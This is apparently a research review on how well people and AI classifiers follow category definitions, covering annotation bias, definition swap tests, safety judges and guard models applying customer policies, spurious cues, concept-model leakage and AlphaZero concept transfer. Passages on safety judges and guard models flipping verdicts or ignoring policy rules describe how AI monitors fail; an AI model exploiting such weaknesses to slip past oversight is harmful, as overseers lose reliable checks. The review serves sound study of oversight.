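The people who moved towards a model may have learned something from it. Glickman and Sharot tested this with 120 people who estimated what share of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, by a similar amount relative to the spread of people's scores. But people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. So learning from a model can improve or damage a person's judgement, and the person may not notice the damage.

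The control group's labels are also uncertain. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how models and people label texts for research. Agreement between human experts fell from 93 to 60 per cent on texts where models disagreed. Some of the New York quotes were probably hard to label too, so a second panel working without suggestions might have disagreed with the first.

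When people disagree in the ordinary way, their mistakes vary, and a majority vote can cancel some of them out. But five people who have all seen the same model's suggestion may all make the same mistake, and the vote then only makes it look more certain. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, so they would probably trust these labels more.

In the New York experiment, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions agreed with GPT-4 at an F1 score of 0.79, and people who saw Llama's agreed with Llama at 0.79, although the two models agreed with each other at only 0.62. We would expect these scores if each group followed the model it was given, but they would look similar if two imperfect models had helped both groups towards the same better labels. A different kind of experiment is needed to tell whether people learned from the suggestions or only approved them.

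### Checking labels is not the same as rewriting definitions

In nearly all of these studies, participants accept or change a model's labels. The results may not carry over to users who negotiate over a category, because those users also give reasons and change the definition.

Rewriting the definition might protect her judgement, because to write "a light drizzle can be in-scope" she has to notice something about the salad and take a position on it, whereas she can easily accept a label without thinking. But if the system drafts the definition, she can accept that just as easily. The findings on Choi's experts, who had GPT-4's list, and on the practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study, who loosened their criteria to fit a model's outputs, suggest that people can adopt a model's standards as well as its answers. Both studies were small, and neither compared rewriting with checking.

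No experiment seems to have made that comparison directly. The closest is a study by Wang and colleagues, which compared labelling, rules and written instructions as ways to filter YouTube comments. Participants labelled 100 comments before using any of these methods, so the filters can't have influenced the reference labels, which is an advantage over the Agile Deliberation study. But Wang and colleagues measured how well each filter matched those labels, not whether using a method had changed anyone's idea of an unwanted comment.

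Participants in the study tried hard to correct the model. When a filter made mistakes, they often pasted the misclassified comments into their instructions as examples, or rewrote the instructions to look more like strict rules. They still struggled to get the model to follow their finer preferences.

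## Does the classifier follow a definition the user has rewritten?

Rewriting a category definition changes the classifier only if its labels change with the text. If they don't, a user can think hard about every creamy salad and settle, for her own reasons, on a definition she is ready to defend, yet have no effect on which photos get through.

Definition adherence is how far a classifier's outputs follow the supplied definition rather than the label names or the model's earlier training. Accuracy measures this poorly. The phrase "healthy food" appears often in a model's training data, so the model would probably label most photos of grilled fish and doughnuts correctly without a definition. The definition leads to a different label than the name or training would in cases like the creamy salad, but a test set may contain too few of those to affect the score much.

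### The swap test

Researchers can separate these influences by attaching definitions to the wrong names. For example, if a classifier sorts photos of food into salads, soups and desserts, they can leave the three definitions unchanged and swap the names so that none matches its definition.

| Definition in the instructions | Usual name | Name in the swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly raw vegetables or leaves, served cold | Salad | Soup |
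| A liquid dish eaten with a spoon | Soup | Dessert |
| A sweet dish eaten at the end of a meal | Dessert | Salad |

The model then sees a photo of lettuce and tomatoes. If it follows the definitions, it answers "soup". If it answers "salad", it has kept the usual meaning of the name. "Dessert" fits neither the definitions nor the usual meanings. Every definition needs a new name, because the tester would learn nothing from one that kept its old name.

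In a milder version, the tester replaces the names with placeholders such as LABEL_1, so that the classifier sees no familiar names that might conflict with the definitions.

### Mistral-7B and the reassigned definitions

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran the swap test on 1,000 texts from each of three collections of political texts labelled by people, using ten reshuffles of the definitions. Their main model was Mistral-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

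| | US protest reports (8 categories) | Political violence in Pakistan (12) | Party manifestos (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the reassigned definition | 10.8% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Kept the original label | 55.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Gave some other valid label | 32.4% | 65.3% | 57.9% |
| Gave no valid label | 1.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Expected match with the definition from random picking | 12.5% | 8.3% | 2.0% |

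The last row is 100 divided by the number of categories. Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions hardly more often than it would have by picking labels at random, and slightly less often on the protest reports.

However, on two of the three collections, Mistral-7B's most common response fitted neither the new definitions nor the original labels. That looks more like unreliable classification than continued use of the original labels. The model also wasn't especially good at these tasks when every definition had its proper name, with F1 scores of 0.66, 0.55 and 0.40 on separate test texts.

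Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times larger, did better on the protest and violence reports, following the new definitions in 24.5 per cent of cases on each. This test was smaller, with 200 texts and one reshuffle. On the manifestos, the model never followed the new definitions and kept the original label about half the time.

Further training didn't solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on texts that people had labelled under the original scheme, as a company might train a classifier on its moderators' past decisions. F1 scores under the original definitions rose every time. But in the swap test the models also kept the original labels more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the reassigned definitions less often on the protest reports, and at most two points more often on the other collections. A team that looked only at the F1 score might think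 its classifier had learned to apply the definitions, even though training had mostly taught it the old labels and made it harder to redirect.

Relabelling the examples helped most. Mishra and colleagues gave the models the definitions along with 8 to 20 labelled texts similar to the one being classified. When they reassigned every definition but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's F1 score against the new scheme was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.70.

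This doesn't mean that the model followed the definitions more closely. Examples had also raised scores under the original scheme. On the two collections where examples helped most, Mishra and colleagues could get 74 to 93 per cent of that benefit without a language model, by giving each text the most common label among its neighbours. Old decisions can therefore outweigh a revised definition. If a user's system shows the model salads accepted last week alongside this week's stricter definition, the model will probably follow the earlier decisions.

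### When do definitions make a difference?

Better definitions raise accuracy. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to code news reports by who did what to whom. The codebook distinguishes between closely related actions. For example, a prisoner announcing a hunger strike is coded as "threaten", carrying it out as "protest", and ending it after negotiations as "yield".

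He and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. Macro-F1 was 0.457 when the models saw only the names of the 15 categories. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and worked examples and rules for confusing cases raised it to 0.633. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the same additions raised it from 0.893 to 0.914. So written rules help most with fine distinctions, which are usually the ones a user wants to change, and names are nearly enough for broad ones.

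He and colleagues then gave the models the same full codebook with its entries in reverse order. This changed 21.2 per cent of the predictions on a sample of 312 reports. Accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A user who compares two drafts of a definition could easily mistake the effect of moving a paragraph for the effect of her new wording.

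In their swap test, the models' F1 scores against the reassigned labels were only 0.06 to 0.19. But the instructions still mentioned some of the original names, so the models had contradictory guidance, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this from the effect of familiar names. The placeholder test had the same flaw, but the models did better. They reached an average F1 score of 0.57 with short definitions attached to meaningless names, compared with 0.15 with labelled examples but no full definitions. This suggests that even small models can work from a definition when the label's name doesn't contradict it.

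The effect of changing a definition also depends on the task. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tried every possible pairing of names and definitions on four models. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guesswork. On a general reasoning task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the right pairings and an average of 0.74 with the wrong ones. A model that followed all the wrong pairings would have scored below zero against the dataset's own labels, so GPT-4 seems to have mostly kept to the ordinary meanings of the names. The score of Phi-3, a much smaller model, also hardly changed on this task, but on posts about mental health it fell from 0.32 to 0.11.

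Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote some plainly false definitions, including one that described a contradiction as a statement that must be true. LLaMA-3's score on the reasoning task fell from 0.36 with correct definitions to 0.08 with false ones, while Phi-3's stayed at about 0.22. GPT-4 declined to answer. That may be the most useful response for an overseer, because it alerts her to a problem with her definition instead of giving her plausible labels.

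### Confident mistakes are hard to correct

A model's existing idea of a category can also limit what instructions achieve. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using datasets of toxic comments that define toxicity differently. Some count any disruptive behaviour in a game, while others require an attack on a group of people. The researchers asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and compared the answers with each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for dataset difficulty.

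They also looked at comments that a model had mislabelled when given only the category's name. Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved instructions corrected 34.8 per cent of these mistakes. The rate was 51.8 per cent when the model had rated its confidence at 60 to 70 per cent, but 20.8 per cent when it had rated it above 90. People disagree about toxicity, so some of the "mistakes" may be doubtful labels in the datasets, which instructions ought not to fix. Still, if a user disputes a label that the model gave with high confidence, adding a sentence to the instructions probably won't change it.

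The same experiments also provide good evidence that models respond to definitions. Casanova and colleagues sometimes gave a model the definition from a different dataset. With narrow definitions of hate speech, the models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points fewer comments than the dataset's labels called for. With the broadest definition of gaming toxicity, they flagged 13 points too many. Changing the definition this way is much closer to what a user does than a swap test, because she usually keeps the category's name and makes the category wider or narrower.

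But the models' average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent whichever definition they had. A user can't tell from a model's confidence whether it is applying the definition she intended.

### What happens when only the wording changes?

A classifier that responds to every change in the text causes a different problem, since some changes aren't meant to change its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested models that use a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions to decide whether the agent behaved safely. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and three people checked that each version kept the same duties, scope and exceptions.

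Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtracted this background rate:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewording − share that change when the same prompt runs again

For four smaller commercial models, the average excess was between 1.1 and 7.6 per cent. In three of them, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 6 to 9 per cent of verdicts beyond the background rate. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess.

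The researchers also compared a strict version of the policy with a lenient one, in which, for example, "must not" became "should avoid". Switching to the lenient version changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. Across all five models, 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, as they should be under a more lenient policy.

In Weng and colleagues' figures, the real change affected far more verdicts than the cosmetic changes did, and almost always in the right direction. These figures don't support their conclusion that the models react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. They also criticise GPT-5.6-sol because 31 per cent of its changed verdicts were on clear cases after cosmetic rewording. But rewording changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did, so most of those changes were probably random.

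A small effect of wording can matter when a user has few labels. In its first rounds, Agile Deliberation compares candidate definitions on only five or ten labelled photos, so one classification that depends on phrasing could decide which definition the user gets.

### Moving a boundary is easier than swapping names

A user who edits a definition of healthy food wants to change which foods count as healthy, not swap the names of categories. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows whether a model adopts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can learn a new boundary. They also tested only open models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and He and colleagues tested only models at the small end of that range. GPT-4 is the only large commercial model in these swap tests, and it is now old.

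Tests with realistic policies are more favourable. Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's moderation policy in stages. With only a short description of each label, the models flagged far more than the 2.7 per cent of random posts that people judged unsafe. Adding detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 scores by up to 25 per cent. Every model improved, including the frontier models Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6.

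This is good evidence that policy text affects a classifier in practice. It doesn't show that the models applied each rule, because a long list of exceptions might make a model less likely to flag anything. Majumdar and colleagues asked the open model Gemma 4 for the rules behind decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Half of the policy's 177 rules never appeared in its answers, though some may not have applied to any of the posts.

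*LPG* (2026) tests this more directly. It takes content that breaks a policy and deletes only the rules that the content breaks. A model that follows the text should then call the content safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so 64 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The test is like a user deleting the line that excludes creamy salads and checking whether the salads come back.

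### Models built to follow a customer's policy

Several specialised safety models are worse than general ones at following a rewritten definition. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms. On random Bluesky posts, its F1 score was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model it came from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Supplying the new policy therefore helped Llama Guard a little, but not nearly enough to make up for its specialised training.

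Shieldstral was trained to apply other people's policies, which Llama Guard was not designed to do. Shieldstral flagged 34 per cent of the random posts and had an F1 score of 0.13, against 0.35 for the corresponding general model. In *LPG*'s deletion test, DynaGuard-8B, a model for checking custom rules, changed its verdict to safe only 36 per cent of the time, much less often than the smaller Qwen3-4B.

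One likely reason is that a model trained under only one policy can learn to give the right answers without using the policy's text. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that several earlier safety models were trained and tested under a single policy, even LlavaGuard, which was advertised as configurable.

The training method in *SingGuard* (2026) is meant to stop a model from relying on memorised categories. Its developers show the model the same content under several edited policies and work out the correct label again for each one. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing. The researchers show a model the same image under two policies that require opposite labels, and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right.

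Scoring pairs instead of single answers makes a large difference. Suppose one definition allows creamy dressing and another excludes it, and a classifier accepts the same ten creamy salads under both. It gets 10 of 20 answers right, or 50 per cent, but none of the ten pairs right.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a customer supplies. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside ten frontier models in *SafePyramid*, using 1,000 generated conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, averaging 16, 29 and 33 rules. The easiest policies had separate rules, the next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed similar rules in invented terms, so models couldn't rely on familiar words. The model had to list exactly the rules the chatbot had broken, usually about six.

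| Share of cases with exactly the right list | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If a model judged each of 16 rules correctly 96 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the full list right about 52 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.52). With 29 rules, the same model would get about 31 per cent of lists right. GPT-5.5's scores are close to both figures, so much of its decline on the second set of policies may come from having more rules to judge. Its decline with invented terms is too large to explain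 this way.

The same arithmetic doesn't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard's score drops so far on the longer policies. Its score on separate rules implies about 18 per cent, but it got 2 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues had it judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, it reached 42.3 per cent. It seems to apply most rules correctly on their own but to make mistakes when it has to combine them. A line such as "exclude heavy creamy dressing but allow a light drizzle" is a rule with an exception, and a definition that a user has revised over many rounds may contain dozens of these.

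GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as one it had endorsed. When a policy had an exception, models often relied on one phrase that resembled the exception's condition and missed details showing that it didn't apply. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from its lowest setting to its highest improved a more forgiving version of the score by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on those with invented terms. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the benchmark, because three other models decided the correct answers by majority vote, though human experts agreed with those answers over 90 per cent of the time in the samples they checked.

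### Sometimes the definition is at fault

A label can be marked wrong even when the model followed the text. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose auditing the codebook before blaming the model. They find the categories a model most often confuses, read five to ten examples of each confusion, and decide what went wrong. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the reference label may be wrong, the text may be vague or contradictory, or the text may leave open what the category should include, which requires a new decision. They rewrite the codebook only when the text is vague or contradictory. The creamy salad needs a new decision, which an audit can point out but the user has to make.

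Tai and Li tried this on two entries in the codebook for political violence in Pakistan. The entry for "other" mostly described events that didn't fit elsewhere. The entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds, even without any sign that the killer had singled out the victim. They rewrote both entries and tested them on 1,045 new reports. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. Its score for riots also rose, from 0.725 to 0.771, although they hadn't changed that entry.

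In the swap tests, which Tai and Li worked on with Mishra, the same model followed only 24.5 per cent of the reassigned definitions on texts from this collection. So a model can respond to a sensible clarification even if it mostly fails to follow absurd definitions. But these revisions brought the text closer to labels that people had already given, so they don't show how well the model would follow an unusual boundary. Casanova and colleagues' results suggest it might do worse. If so, users with the most distinctive ideas of healthy food would find the classifier hardest to change.

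People don't follow written definitions perfectly either. The other codebook that Tai and Li audited sorts politicians' statements about European summits by who gets the credit or blame. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Other coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many hard cases in discussion without writing the answers down. A model has only the written version, unless somebody gives it examples.

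A revision that helps one model can also harm another. Tai and Li wrote a new entry for shared credit to fix mistakes by Google's Gemma. It raised Gemma's F1 score for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. So a user who keeps rewriting her definition until the labels look right may be fitting it to one model, and it could still fail to describe what she means by healthy food.

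## Where does the data-frame account fail when the model's categories are opaque?

A definition can match a classifier's labels on every photo the user checks even if the classifier sorts the photos by something else. A category is opaque if users can't inspect the grouping the model uses, or can't state it in words they share. Klein's data-frame theory explains how people discover that they have misread a situation, but it assumes that something will eventually show them they were wrong.

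That assumption comes partly from how Klein's company gathered its cases. For example, Sieck and colleagues describe 14 incidents in which the company's own researchers got lost while driving. The researchers explained how they got lost, how they realised it and how they found their way again. People who never discover a mistake cannot give such an account, so the theory explains little about them.

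### What people need in order to catch a mistake

In the cases Klein's group describes, correcting a wrong frame depends on three conditions, though the group doesn't list them. There must be evidence that could contradict the frame, and the person must know enough to notice the contradiction and be able to think of another frame. Joe, the lost trainee pilot, saw a river that didn't fit his route, could read a map well enough to notice the mismatch, and could imagine being 30 miles further east.

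An opaque classifier makes each of these harder to get. The river was there whatever Joe believed, but the user of a classifier sees only its labels, on photos that she or the system has picked. If the cue the model really uses appears in exactly those photos that fit her idea of the category, none of the labels will conflict with that idea.

The dietitian's experience also helps less. Experts notice mismatches because they know what to expect in their field, but her expertise is in food, and hardly anyone knows what to expect of a particular neural network. When she sees an odd label, she can't easily tell whether it is an error, reflects a subtle distinction, or is based on a cue that has nothing to do with food.

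She also has to think of a cue before she can suspect that the model uses it. Some cues are obvious once somebody mentions them, but others may be patterns across thousands of numbers that no existing word describes.

### A classifier that recognises daylight

Suppose a company trains a "healthy food" classifier on photos from a recipe site. The site's contributors photograph their salads and grain bowls by a window at lunchtime, and their burgers and pizzas under restaurant lamps at night. Daylight separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier learns to recognise daylight. Some real chest X-ray models made a similar mistake by relying on the markers for left and right.

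The user starts with the definition "mostly vegetables, fruit or whole grains" and reviews 40 photos from the same site. The classifier accepts a plate of grilled fish, which she also considers healthy, so she adds grilled fish to the definition. It rejects some vegetable tempura and she agrees, so she excludes fried dishes. Her definition now predicts all 40 labels, and the classifier's F1 score against her own labels is 1.00. Then the company uses the classifier on photos that people take with their phones at all hours.

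| | Healthy, in daylight | Healthy, at night | Unhealthy, in daylight | Unhealthy, at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | Healthy | Unhealthy | Healthy | Unhealthy |
| Photos she reviewed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| New photos | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |

The classifier accepts 45 of the 100 new photos, but only 30 of those show healthy food, and it misses all 20 healthy dinners. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 score has fallen to 0.63.

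The user reasoned sensibly throughout. We can see where things went wrong by using a formal version of the data-frame theory from Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*. A person extracts evidence E from a scene, considers some hypotheses, and gives each hypothesis H a score s(E, H) between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence. She looks for more evidence or more hypotheses only while

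max s(E, H) < δ

where δ is the score she regards as good enough. Her hypothesis about food explains every label, so it scores 1 and she stops. "The classifier accepts photos taken in daylight" would also score 1, but she never had a reason to consider it.

Reviewing more photos from the recipe site wouldn't help, as the usual rule for updating odds shows:

odds after = odds before × P(labels | food) / P(labels | daylight)

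Both hypotheses predict every label with certainty, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. She will probably feel more confident with each batch anyway, because each batch fits her view.

This differs from fixation because the user has no contrary evidence to explain away, whereas Joe had a mismatched runway. Advice about taking anomalies seriously can't help her until she sees a salad at night or a burger by a window. A system like Agile Deliberation might not show her either, because its search for borderline foods doesn't deliberately vary the light.

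### Would the model's explanation mention the light?

The classifier's stated reason for accepting a salad might be "fresh vegetables, nothing fried". This would accurately describe the salad even if the label depended entirely on the window.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) devised a way to check whether a model's description of its own behaviour can produce that behaviour. They used examples to teach made-up words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. For one word, they collected questions with single-sentence answers and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word inside the model, until a request using the word produced single-sentence answers.

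Next, they asked the model what the word meant, although nobody had given it a definition. Finally, they replaced the made-up word in the request with the model's description and measured whether the description changed the answers in the same way as the word had. In the table, 0 per cent is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Behaviour | Made-up word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
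|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |

The long descriptions did surprisingly well, averaging 83 per cent against 92 per cent for the made-up words. But a more powerful model wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so they aren't simply Gemma's own account. A description can also work without being accurate. The researchers had trained one word on incorrect answers, and its description specified random words, cut-off sentences and misspellings. Following that description produces wrong answers, but perhaps not the kind the word was trained on.

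Gemma's single-word synonyms are more worrying. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the word had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Detailed" is a sensible synonym for a word that produces long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made the answers slightly shorter. So how sensible a stated reason sounds is a poor guide to whether it has any effect.

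These experiments concern the style of a small model's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the reasons a classifier gives for labelling photos. They also test whether a description is enough to produce a behaviour, not whether it caused a particular output. If the user gave a second classifier the definition "fresh vegetables, nothing fried", it could pick almost the same photos from her 40 even if the first classifier had relied on the light. She would learn more by photographing the same salad in different light. If the label changed, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

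### Can people learn a category that only the machine has?

The user understands daylight as soon as somebody suggests it. A grouping that matches no human idea is harder to understand. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think such groupings are common and that people should invent words for them. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any concept, but they think such descriptions are too clumsy to use, as if we had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time.

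They also think new words would guard against wishful thinking. In 2017, OpenAI reported a single unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to forget that what the unit tracks probably differs from what we mean by sentiment. A user could call her classifier's category "healthy-M", with M for machine, to remind herself that it may differ from hers.

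Their paper includes three small experiments with made-up words. In two of them, the word conveys a human idea to the model. One word helped a model write answers of a requested length. The other made its answers more varied, which they tested by asking it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. Without the new word, the model kept choosing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number even after 100 tries. The new word raised that chance substantially.

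Only the last experiment conveys a concept from machine to human, which is the direction an overseer needs. The researchers had the model rate its own answers out of five, then trained a new word on the difference between its best- and worst-rated answers. Answers averaged 3.8 when the prompt asked for "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not". Reading the results, the researchers noticed that the model rated effusive writing highly and refusals poorly. This discovery is useful but modest, and they still had to interpret the word by looking at examples.

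People disagree about how far apart human and model concepts are. Some expect larger models to converge on human concepts, while Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen once machines do things that people can't. Research on chess programs gives some support to each side. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the internal numbers of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, without human games. But in another strong chess model, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could identify ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers and only 50 to 65 per cent in the later ones (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). The later layers may have replaced the human ideas, or may just store them in a form that is harder to read.

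### Four world champions learn from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They compared sequences of moves that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a pattern v in the network's internal numbers that was at least as strong in the chosen sequence at every step:

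v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ, for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers after t steps of the chosen sequence and the worse one, respectively. Many patterns can satisfy this, so the researchers took the pattern they could find that used the fewest of these numbers.

Next, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving that concept. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently represent those concepts better than human games did.

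The pupils in the final test were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
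| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first sends the bishop further up the board, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour helps White, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's move weakens the defence of Black's king. White can then later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four before the lesson and two of four after it.

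The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in general, so the four may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with such experienced players. The gain is probably real, but it is less certain than they suggest. They report an average of 0.85 more puzzles solved per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two, and a spread that wide implies a standard error of about 0.3 or more.

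Opacity therefore isn't always permanent, at least for world champions given carefully chosen examples. But what they learned would be hard to write into a category definition. Even the researchers found it unclear what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They also kept only concepts that another program could learn, so the results are weak evidence about the many they removed.

Chess also has a winner, which gives people a reason to adopt AlphaZero's ideas, but there is no such test for "healthy food". Even if the user learned to predict her classifier's labels perfectly, she would still have to decide whether she agreed with them.

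### Making the classifier use human words

Designers can also make the model use people's concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on concepts that people have named, then calculates the label from those scores. Zheng and colleagues used one in a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer. The prototype scores a picture on seven features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks, and lists which features count for and against each diagnosis. Doctors can correct a score, point out an area the model missed, or add a diagnosis, and the prototype then updates its suggestions.

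This design suits Klein's theory well, because doctors can dispute the data and compare several frames instead of just accepting or rejecting an answer. Zheng and colleagues present the prototype without a user study, so it is unknown whether it helps doctors.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that during training these models often also encode hidden information in their named concept scores, because it makes the final answer more accurate. Suppose a "healthy food" model scores "contains vegetables" at 0.9 for salads in daylight and 0.7 for salads at night. Both scores count as a yes, so the model looks perfectly accurate about vegetables, but its final step can still use the difference to separate day from night.

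*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that accurate concept scores don't guarantee that the concepts mean what people think they mean. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes between hidden information about the final label and hidden information about another concept. The hidden information also makes corrections less dependable, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). In the example, a user who raises the vegetable score from 0.7 to 0.9 may unknowingly signal daytime to the final step.

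One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the final step. This would remove the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but also useful differences of degree, such as how much cream is on a salad.

Researchers can test for leakage too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures, so that "has wings" might go with a photo of a lorry. The shuffled labels carry no information about the pictures, so a model that really works through its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent with ten classes. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage, while the existing LF-CBM design leaked strongly. Leakage is therefore a defect of particular designs, and people can find and fix it.

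Even a model without leaks might get a concept wrong. If all the training photos for "fresh" showed food in daylight, the "fresh" score could measure daylight instead. Still, "does this look fresh?" is a narrower question than "is this healthy?", so a user has a better chance of noticing a mistake.

### How radiologists dealt with tools they couldn't inspect

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, with ten months of observation that began in 2019. The radiologists formed their own opinion of a scan before looking at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases the researchers saw, and the radiologists became less certain.

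The doctors looking for lung cancer investigated their disagreements with the tool. They zoomed in on the spot it had marked, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan and compared it with older ones. One doctor, faced with three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

The breast cancer specialists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. One couldn't see why it had marked some calcium deposits and not others, saying "They all look identical to me". In the third department, radiologists estimated children's bone age from a single X-ray of the hand. They wondered whether the tool was using the wrist, and some began to doubt their own reading. Radiologists in these two departments either regularly ignored the AI's results or accepted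 them without much reflection.

The lung specialists never found out how their tool worked. They used it successfully because the scan showed the lung in enough detail for them to check the tool's marks and answer their own questions. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that clinicians should be able to understand how a model arrives at its recommendations so that they can engage with it critically. The lung specialists are a partial counterexample, because they engaged critically without that understanding.

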